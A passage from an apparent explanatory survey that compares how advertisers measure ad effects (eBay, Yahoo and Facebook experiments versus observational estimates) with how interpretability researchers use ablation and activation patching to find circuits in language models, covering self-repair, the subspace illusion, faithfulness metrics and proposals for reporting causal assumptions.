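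Gupta and colleagues divided the compensation into three parts:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalization

Suppression heads lower the score of a name the network already favours. After an ablation they have less to suppress, so they subtract less. These heads normally subtracted about 1.1 from the logit difference in the 410-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, where subtracting less could therefore offset little of the ablation's effect. Other components still helped compensate in the larger model. When the researchers prevented selected backup heads from responding, the loss there rose from 0.58 to 0.88. The results cover only name-completion prompts, and the researchers do not know whether other abilities follow the same pattern.

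Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly released opposition, meaning that later units that were pushing against an answer push less when the support for it weakens. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Most of the later units responded in proportion to the change, and many of them had been pushing against the correct verdict before any intervention. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead have done nothing at first and then responded sharply.

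Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 opposed the main neurons in this way and another 16 reinforced them. They selected units associated with words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not apply to the whole network. They attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalization, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The difference may be partly due to the intervention, because replacing a neuron's value with its value from another statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

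### Comparing the ads with the heads

Backup and erasure can produce identical measurements. In the earlier example, head A had a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0.5 because head B took over when A was gone. The same numbers would result if B normally cancelled most of A's output:

| | A's normal contribution | B's normal contribution | Pair's normal total | Pair's total without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
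| B is a backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B erases A's output | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the output by 0.5 in both cases, even though A supplies everything the pair contributes in the first case and most of what A writes in the second never affects the output.

eBay's ads on its own name resemble the first case, with the free link as the backup. The advertising counterpart of erasure is a sale that the customer later returns, where the ad keeps its credit and the refund appears elsewhere in the accounts. An advertiser deciding whether to keep paying has little need to tell these cases apart. If sales barely fall without the ad, the ad isn't worth much, at least while rivals stay away and the free link keeps its place.

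Someone trying to explain how a network produced an answer does need to tell them apart. If B is only a backup, an explanation that omits A because ablating it did little harm has left out the component the network used. Rushing and Nanda think this problem is usually manageable when finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. That argument fails when repair is complete, as it was in the smaller Pythia models.

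Philosophers call the backup case preemption. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway, so whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on her throw. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, then it breaks only if Suzy throws. The researchers apply this method to networks by keeping some later components at their normal values during an ablation. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, this raised the score of the main name-copying heads from 0.14 to 1.16, above the scores of their backups. eBay could not run the equivalent test, because it would have had to remove the ads while preventing shoppers from switching to the free link.

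The two cases also differ in that eBay's ad mostly carried shoppers who already intended to visit the site, whereas a name-copying head does part of the computation that produces the answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism that might make the cases more alike. An early component may signal that a task needs doing, and the first capable head then does it. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds. The signal would then be like the shopper's intention, and the heads like alternative routes to the site. Rushing and Nanda consider the mechanism speculative, and note that some kinds of head do not seem to have substitutes.

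Like eBay, engineers who want to make a model smaller care about what they would lose by cutting something. The answer may differ between models, just as eBay's result did not hold for Edmunds. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the name-retrieving heads at lower precision, a common way to save memory. About 55 percent of the loss in direct contribution reached the output in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 91 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one.

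## Yahoo and Facebook compare statistical estimates with randomized experiments

eBay's regressions relied on totals for whole market areas. Yahoo and Facebook have much finer records, which show who saw an ad, when they saw it, and often what they bought afterwards. Researchers at both companies tested whether such records could replace an experiment. They ran a randomized experiment, set the control group aside, and estimated the ads' effect from the remaining data, as an ordinary advertiser would have to. Then they compared this observational estimate (one made without random assignment) with the experimental result.

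### Activity bias at Yahoo

In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (2015), Lewis, Rao and Reiley review three of these tests, which they first published in 2011. In one, a national brand advertised on Yahoo for one day. People who saw the ad searched for terms related to the brand about twice as often that day as usual. But a randomly chosen control group, who saw an unrelated ad, also searched for the brand much more that day. The difference between the two groups, the actual effect of the ad, was 5.1 percent.

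The researchers call this problem activity bias. People who are more active online on a given day are more likely to see an ad, and they also do more of everything else online, including searching, shopping and opening accounts. Comparing people with themselves on other days doesn't solve the problem, because a person's online activity can vary widely from day to day.

The bias also appeared across unrelated websites. In another test, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them either a video promoting Yahoo or a political ad. Both groups visited Yahoo much more that day. The third test concerned an online brokerage that advertised on Yahoo Finance. Even people who saw an irrelevant ad were much more likely to sign up with the brokerage that day than on other days.

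Selection can also make an ad look worse than it is. Lewis and Reiley matched about 1.6 million customers of a large retailer to their Yahoo accounts and randomly made 81 percent of them eligible to see the retailer's ads. Sales were nearly 5 percent higher in that group, although the difference was not statistically significant. When they instead compared eligible customers who saw the ads with eligible customers who did not, the ads seemed to reduce sales by three times the increase measured in the experiment. This happened because heavy Yahoo users bought less from this retailer, as they had before the campaign.

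| Campaign | Without the control group | With the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Brand ad on Yahoo | Searches for the brand about doubled | 5.1% more searches |
| Video promoting Yahoo | Large rise in visits to Yahoo | Small effect, not statistically significant |
| Online brokerage | Sign-ups jumped on the day of the ad | A similar jump among people who saw an unrelated ad |
| Retailer | Sales fell, by three times the experimental effect | Sales rose by nearly 5%, not statistically significant |

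A better observational method worked in the retailer's case. Heavy and light Yahoo users differed by a steady amount, so the researchers could compare changes in each group's purchases, much as eBay had compared changes on MSN and Google. The result was close to the experimental one, and more precise. It also suggested that 93 percent of the extra sales were in physical stores and that 78 percent came from people who never clicked an ad, so a count of online sales after clicks would have missed most of the effect. The same method would have failed for the one-day brand campaign, because people who saw the ad differed from those who didn't only while the ad was running.

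### How ads reach people who were already likely to buy

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 US campaigns that ran on Facebook in 2015, with 500 million user observations in total. Facebook randomly assigned each person in a campaign's target audience to a test group or a control group. Companies bid for each ad space in an automatic auction. Whenever the campaign won a space on a control user's page, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead, so control users saw what they would have seen without the campaign.

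Many people in the test group never saw the ad either, and they differed from the people who did. One reason was activity bias. For example, someone on vacation may be offline, and so neither see the ad nor shop online.

Targeting was another source of bias. During a campaign, Facebook's delivery system learns which kinds of people respond and raises the advertiser's bids for them, so the ad increasingly reaches people who were likely to buy anyway. Targeting usually makes the ad look more effective than it is, but it can also make it look less effective. If the system optimizes for clicks, it may favor people who click on many ads but buy little.

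The auction also affects who sees an ad. An advertiser tends to win the auctions for the people it values most, but the outcome also depends on other companies' bids. Suppose a tent company outbids a sleeping-bag company for keen campers, and some of those campers buy a sleeping bag to go with their new tent. The people who missed the sleeping-bag ad will then include some of the sleeping-bag company's best customers, so comparing them with the people who saw it will make the ad look less effective than it was.

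None of this undermines the experiment, because Facebook makes the same adjustments to bids in both groups.

### Matching people on what Facebook knew about them

One of the campaigns, for a retailer, involved 25.5 million people. The test group's purchase rate was 0.045 percent and the control group's was 0.033 percent. (Facebook multiplied all the rates by an undisclosed constant, which does not affect the lifts.) Only 37 percent of the test group saw the ad, and people who did not see it presumably did not respond to it, so

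effect on people who saw the ad = (test rate − control rate) / share of the test group who saw it

This gives about 0.033 percentage points. People who saw the ad bought at a rate of 0.079 percent, so without it they would have bought at about 0.046 percent, and the lift was 73 percent.

An advertiser without a control group could compare the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not, whose purchase rate was 0.025 percent. This comparison gives a lift of 216 percent. The paper reports 316 percent, apparently because it uses the ratio of the two rates instead of the increase. Matching people by age and gender, a common method in the industry, did not improve the estimate, giving a lift of 222 percent.

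More ambitious methods use a propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of seeing the ad, given everything on record about them. The analyst sorts people into bands with similar scores and, within each band, compares those who saw the ad with those who did not. Suppose an ad has no effect, and that 1,000 people each have a 20 percent chance of seeing it and a 1 percent chance of buying, while another 1,000 each have an 80 percent chance of seeing it and a 4 percent chance of buying. Overall, 3.4 percent of people who see the ad buy, compared with 1.6 percent of the rest, so the ad appears to more than double the purchase rate. Comparing people within each band removes this false effect, because the two groups there buy at the same rate.

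The method works only if, within each band, people who saw the ad would have been as likely to buy without it as people who didn't see it. Gordon and colleagues had unusually good data, including users' characteristics, census data for their zip codes, how active they were on each device, and a score that summarized thousands of behavioral variables. The table shows the lift in purchases for four of the campaigns. The middle column lists the paper's figures, corrected by subtracting 100 points, and the last column lists estimates made with bands of propensity scores and all the data.

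| Campaign | Experiment | People who saw the ad against people who did not | Propensity-score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 2.4 million people | 30% | 117% | 94% |
| Retailer, 25.5 million people | 73% | 216% | 99% |
| Online seller, 71 million people | 2.4% | 3,974% | 1,724% |
| Retailer, 9.8 million people | 2.4% | 26% | −13% |

Adding a regression within each band brought the estimate for the second campaign to 74 percent, almost exactly right. For the third campaign, however, even the best method gave 1,306 percent. Only 6.6 percent of the test group saw that ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that this gave the delivery system ample scope to select the people most likely to buy. In half of the studies, every method misestimated the lift in purchases by a factor of three, and an advertiser without an experiment could not tell whether its campaign was one of these.

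The usual diagnostic check did little to reveal the error. After matching, people who had seen the ad closely resembled those who hadn't on the recorded variables, as intended, but the check can't detect differences in anything Facebook did not record. The researchers also calculated how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to predict both seeing the ad and buying to account for the error. In some campaigns, the trait would have needed more explanatory power than all the recorded variables combined.

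### More than 5,000 features

These methods may have been too simple, or the data still too limited. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, counting each pair of test and control groups as one experiment. The data included over 5,000 features, among them users' interests, their past purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to respond to the ad. That estimate helps determine who wins the auction, so it directly captures part of the selection of who sees the ad.

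They used neural networks to calculate propensity scores and sorted people into 100 bands. They also tried double machine learning, which adds a second model that predicts whether each person would buy. Each person's prediction error is what they did (1 for a purchase, 0 for none) minus the predicted probability that they would buy without the ad. The estimate is then

effect = average error for people who saw the ad − weighted average error for people who did not

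The weights favor people who did not see the ad but whose records resemble those of people who did. Suppose people who saw the ad bought 0.4 percentage points more often than the model predicted. If similar people who did not see it also bought 0.3 points more often than predicted, the method attributes 0.3 points to model error and estimates the ad's effect as the remaining 0.1 points. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the people at a time and applied them to the remaining third, so that no one's purchase could influence the prediction for that person.

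Early outcomes include viewing a product page, middle ones include adding an item to a cart, and late ones include purchases. The median lifts were as follows:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These numbers come from the 2022 version of the paper. The published version, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), reports median experimental lifts of 28, 19 and 6 percent and reaches the same conclusion.

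Both methods usually improved on a plain comparison of people who did and did not see the ad. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the cases, and propensity-score bands did so in about 40 percent. But the remaining errors were much larger than the ads' effects. For late outcomes, the typical error of double machine learning was 57 percentage points, compared with a typical lift of 5. In 75 percent of the experiments that found a statistically significant lift, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one.

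Both methods did better when few people would have bought without the ad, because there was little selection to correct. They did worse on remarketing campaigns, which target people who have already dealt with the advertiser. These are also the campaigns where advertisers have the most reason to suspect they are paying for sales they would have made anyway.

### What the records left out

Gordon and colleagues think the errors came more from the data than from the models. Each time an ad space opens up, Facebook runs a new auction to decide which ad to show, and the result depends on the bids, budgets and predictions at that moment. But the researchers' features described people, mostly as they were on the Sunday before the campaign started. To model who saw the ad properly, they would have needed to know, for every auction, how likely the ad was to take part, to win, and then to appear on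 the person's screen. Platforms don't usually keep this information because there are billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

Better records might therefore make statistical estimates more accurate. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a researcher built a bidding system, kept the details of each bid request, and obtained an estimate that matched the result of an experiment. They say this approach needs testing on more campaigns and more sophisticated platforms.

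Complete records could also make matching impossible, because matching compares similar people who did and did not see the ad. Gordon and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that if a fully predictable system determined who saw an ad, and the analyst had all the data it used, every propensity score would be 0 or 1 and there would be nobody left to compare. Matching therefore needs records of everything that links exposure to purchases, but it also needs some exposure to depend on accidents unrelated to buying, such as missing a train and opening Facebook at a different time.

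A neural network is an extreme example of this. The input and the earlier layers completely determine what an attention head computes, so two ordinary runs can't have the same earlier values but different outputs from that head. To make that comparison, an analyst has to change the head's output.

### How many people an experiment needs

Random assignment removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) illustrates this with typical figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo. Over two weeks, the average customer spends $7, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The ads cost 14 cents per person. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, a 25 percent return requires 35 cents in extra sales per person, which is a 5 percent increase.

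With n people in each group, the expected ratio of the measured effect to its standard error is

t = √(n/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

With 100,000 people in each group, t is about 1.04, and the experiment would fail to detect this profitable campaign 74 percent of the time, even with a fairly lenient significance threshold. With a million in each group, t is 3.30, and the experiment would detect it about 95 percent of the time.

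Even that shows only that the ads had some effect. To break even, they have to add 28 cents in sales per person, 7 cents less than a 25 percent return requires. Detecting that 7-cent difference, which is one-fifth of the full 35-cent effect, takes 25 times as many people, or 50 million in this example. Lewis and Rao (2015) found in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* that the median confidence interval for the return on investment across 25 real experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide. eBay's interval was similarly wide.

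Waiting longer to catch delayed purchases often makes the estimate less precise. Each extra week adds some of the ad's effect but also more ordinary variation in spending. Lewis and colleagues show that an extra week raises the t-statistic only if the ad's effect that week is more than about half its average effect in the earlier weeks. If the effect fades quickly, we can't learn much about the long run from an experiment.

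Observational methods can use every customer and need no holdout, but the larger sample only makes a biased estimate more precise. Lewis and Rao give an example in which an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already just 1 percentage point more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference would be 60 times as large as the break-even effect.

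Researchers made a follow-up experiment at Yahoo more efficient by using test and control groups of equal size, leaving out people who would not have seen the ads in either group, and using two years of past purchases to account for some of the variation in spending. They again found a 5 percent rise in sales, and this time it was statistically significant. Facebook's experiments are larger, with a median of 7.4 million people in the 2022 study, but about 40 percent of the results for late outcomes were still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

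### Split tests that show each ad to different people

Advertisers also use experiments to find out which of two ads works better. This is harder than testing one ad against none, because random assignment determines only which ad a person can be shown, and the delivery system still selects who sees it. The system learns separately for each ad, so the two can reach very different audiences.

Suppose a gym tests an ad that shows weightlifting against one that shows a yoga class. The ads are equally persuasive, and each leads 2 percent of people who already exercise to join and 1 percent of everyone else. If people who exercise make up 80 percent of the audience the ad platform chooses for the weightlifting ad, but only 20 percent of the yoga ad's, then 1.8 percent of the first audience will join and 1.2 percent of the second. The weightlifting ad will look 50 percent better, although swapping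 the audiences would reverse the result.

Some experiments in the 2022 Facebook study had several test groups, each with its own control group. Advertisers can use this design to compare ads. Each lift is a valid estimate of one ad's effect on the people who saw it, but the difference between the lifts still mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience. Gordon and colleagues note that even an ordinary experiment on Facebook measures an ad together with the platform's delivery system.

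That may be the right thing to measure for a gym that only wants to know which ad to keep running on Facebook. It becomes misleading if the gym concludes that people prefer weightlifting and puts the winning picture on a billboard, where no algorithm chooses who sees it. To learn which picture is more persuasive, the gym would need to show both to the same mix of people.

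## Misleading interventions inside networks

Setting part of a network to a chosen value, regardless of the input, removes confounding much as randomly assigning ads does. But much of the evidence about networks comes from observing them without intervening, and it can mislead in the same way as eBay's click records. Interventions also have their own problems.

### Observing a network without changing it

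Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. They also look at which words an attention head draws on, or find a feature that is active whenever a certain behavior occurs. None of this shows that the network uses what they found, because the input text causes both the activations and the output.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the order of the two names affects both activations throughout the network and how the network finds the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a direction in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small whose value differed clearly enough between the two orders for a probe to tell them apart. Changing that direction can't affect anything, because the next matrix multiplies it by zero. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability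 Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites similar cases in a larger model, where some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions that involved it.

Complete records don't solve this problem, because the input fixes every activation. Patching makes a component vary independently of the rest.

An intervention can also create states that never occur naturally. People in a holdout group go a few weeks without one company's ads, which is a fairly ordinary experience. A patched network combines part of one run with the rest of another, and perhaps no input would produce that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose the normal activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of one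 point into another. Copying from (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the center, outside the disc. With enough patches of this kind, some are bound to land outside. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they may respond in ways they never do on real text.

### The subspace illusion

Patching a whole layer changes many features at once, so researchers also look for single directions that carry one piece of information. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search. It adjusts a direction until copying the value along it from a run on one input to a run on another changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The method doesn't check whether the network uses that direction in ordinary runs.

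Let v be a direction of length 1. An activation's value along v is its dot product with v, and the patch is

patched target = target + (source's value along v − target's value along v) × v

Makelov and colleagues showed that v can have the predicted effect by mixing two unrelated directions. One, called disconnected, varies with the input but does not affect the output. The other, called dormant, would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on all ordinary inputs.

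For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the rest of the network uses only the second. The source input produces (1, 0) and the target input produces (−1, 0). Copying the first activation from source to target doesn't affect the output because nothing uses it, and copying the second has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), does change the output. The source's value along v is 0.71 and the target's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the target. The result is (0, 1), and no ordinary input sets the second activation to 1. The inputs differ only in the first activation, which is disconnected, but the patch carries that difference to the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

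Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had identified heads in the eighth and ninth layers that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use the signal to copy the right name. The ninth layer's MLP lies between them but seemed to contribute little. A matrix reduces its 3,072 internal activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected from the output.

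The researchers ran the search inside this MLP and in the residual stream just after it, then tested both directions on sentences with new names, places and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100 percent means the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

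| Patch | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. (No direction in the stream is cut off from every later component, so "disconnected" there means only that the three main name-copying heads ignore it when deciding where to attend.)

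The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is not evidence that a layer has learned anything.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that a popular fact-editing method, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, can work by activating a dormant direction. That would explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

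Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not care how the edit works. Advertisers are often in this position. If a store has never sent out a discount code, sending one might raise sales considerably, which is a good reason to send it. But the code can't explain last month's sales, and most interpretability researchers want something closer to that kind of explanation.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

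Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and describe these results as discoveries about how networks represent information. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. It has three hidden units and copies its input x to the output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal passes through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂. Wu and colleagues applied the test from the GPT-2 experiment to h₃, removing the disconnected part and patching what remained. The output rose only to 1.8, 20 percent of the original effect. This happens because some combined changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel out, and the test classifies the part of h₃ that overlaps with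 them as disconnected. The direction that carries the signal therefore fails the test.

However, this calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1, whereas the original experiments rescaled it. With rescaling, h₃ keeps its full effect, although a footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading diagonal also keeps its full effect when rescaled. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't enough on its own.

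Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50 percent reduction without changing the answer. That is true of a near tie, but the average sentence starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a 46.7 percent reduction in the log odds would bring those odds down to about 6 to 1. Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The original researchers trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many meaningless directions would pass such a test.

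Makelov and colleagues discuss another possible reading of their results, in which the MLP might contain two real signals about the names that cancel out, and the patch would change only one of them. In the two-number example, the activation (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which push the output in opposite directions and cancel in the same way. They consider this reading unlikely because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because, by their argument, such a pair should exist in every MLP between two communicating components. The random-weights experiment supports them by showing that these pairs can exist without any learning. Their own reading is more convincing as an account of which parts GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence.

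The two groups largely agree about the facts of this case. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, patching the residual stream produced the intended name 70 percent of the time, while patching the MLP produced it 4 percent of the time. The groups disagree about how to describe the MLP result and whether such results are common.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the second question easier to study by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay off for every prompt in the test set, so the models behave normally. The researchers disabled the pathways during an intervention to tell whether its success depended on them. They ran 1.4 million interventions.

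Distributed alignment search readily used the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", three of the four kinds of pathway supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of the search's successes. Two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying these cases. A better check kept later neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This check was unreliable for the fourth kind of pathway, where each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

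In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one grammar task when the researchers barred the search from using the direction that carried the real signal. These are candidate cases, since nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The check can also miss abnormal combinations, so the real rates may be higher.

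### Choosing the replacement and the measure

Patching a whole head or layer avoids this problem, but the results still depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise to the network's encoding of the key words with swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL seemed especially important for recalling facts. Their peak effect was two to five times higher than with swapped words, where the peak was hard to see.

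The two methods also identified different heads in the name-completion task. The name-copying heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58 percent of their attention on the right name. After noise was added, they put 26 percent on the right name and 21 percent on the wrong one, so the noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that signal the names' positions recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise was added. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible.

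Swapping still requires choosing which words to swap. When the researchers changed the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly every method found all three. They think the first change traces where the names are, while the second traces the names themselves.

Measuring changes in probability can hide heads that work against the right answer. After a name swap, the original name has a probability of about 3 percent, so patching in a harmful head can lower it by at most about 3 points, and the head looks unimportant. The logit difference can still show the head's effect because it has no lower limit.

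Tests of whole circuits are just as sensitive to how they are run. Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit reproduced 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, replaced activations with values from a single input instead of an average, and ablated at every word position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, and others gave scores below 0. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same settings.

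Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125 percent. In the real circuit, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many poor individual results.

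Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries useful information only about word positions, and that information is the same for every input. A circuit must include this connection if ablation means setting its value to zero, which destroys the information, but can omit it if ablation means substituting the value from another input, which preserves the information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to get this circuit partly wrong, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller's team defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the searches.

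In Facebook's experiments, the obvious replacement for the missing ad was the runner-up in the auction. A network usually has no comparably obvious replacement for a part's output. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing it with zero (zero ablation) if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and with an average if the circuit should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

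### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even after choosing an ablation and a measure, researchers may find more than one answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units, u, v and w, whose output is u − v + w. For any input x between 0 and 1, each unit equals x, and so does the output. Keeping only u gives the right output, and so does keeping only w, so there are two minimal circuits. The paper uses this network to show that some search methods fail to find a minimal circuit because they never try removing the right pair of units.

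Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

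They first looked for circuits that matched the full network on every input, then tried to identify what each neuron in them was computing. Several circuits matched perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They then worked in the other direction, starting with a possible algorithm and searching for neurons whose behavior under intervention matched its steps. More than one algorithm got a perfect score, and the same algorithm fitted several different sets of neurons. They call these explanations incompatible because the explanations account for the same behavior by the same method, but differ on what the network computes or where.

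More data would not settle the matter, since the researchers had already tested every possibility. An advertising campaign's lift, by contrast, has a single true value, and a large enough experiment will get close to it.

Two papers address the same question for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones each retain nearly all of the model's accuracy. This condition is easy to meet, because adding one useless connection to a good circuit produces a second one. The paper therefore also defines strong non-uniqueness, where the two circuits share few connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews the wider evidence, including a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the same answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning.

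If two active pathways in a network can each produce the same behavior, two different circuits can each be a correct but partial description of it. Similarly, eBay's ad and its free link could each bring a shopper to the site. Faithfulness tests can't distinguish this from a case where one circuit is wrong, because they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, including any other pathway.

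Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the network's behavior, any explanation that does so may be good enough. They suggest stricter criteria, or combining several kinds of evidence, for someone who wants to know how the network works.

### Two proposals for reporting results

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists usually do and as the Facebook researchers did for matching. They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the measure captures the behavior being studied. Under their proposal, researchers would list their assumptions in a separate section, explain how to test them or what would count against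 them, and say how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

In Lin and Liu's audit, none of 30 papers had a section like this. Between 19 and 26 of them, depending on how strictly one counts, used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the claim's assumptions. But this evidence is limited. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained such a section. A smaller audit of ten papers covered the main text and found none either. The two coders also often disagreed about how much a paper had disclosed, with an agreement score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality.

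The second proposal deals with statistical uncertainty. Each patch gives an exact result for one sentence, but an average over sentences depends on which ones the researcher happens to test. Researchers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The researcher first specifies the inputs and interventions that the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the interval after n tests extends this far on either side of the average:

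√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the total allowance for error, such as 0.05. The values of δₙ for all n add up to δ, so even someone who checks after every test has at most a 5 percent chance of ever getting an interval that misses the true value. This guarantee requires a wider interval, which after 1,000 tests extends 9.5 percentage points each way, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval that allows only one check.

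A more complex version adapts to how much the results vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. This version needed 102 tests to show that restoring a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90 percent of the logit difference on average, and 357 to show that it recovers at least 95 percent. A three-head circuit also met the 90 percent threshold, after 110 tests, so the procedure can't be used to tell which circuit is the better explanation.

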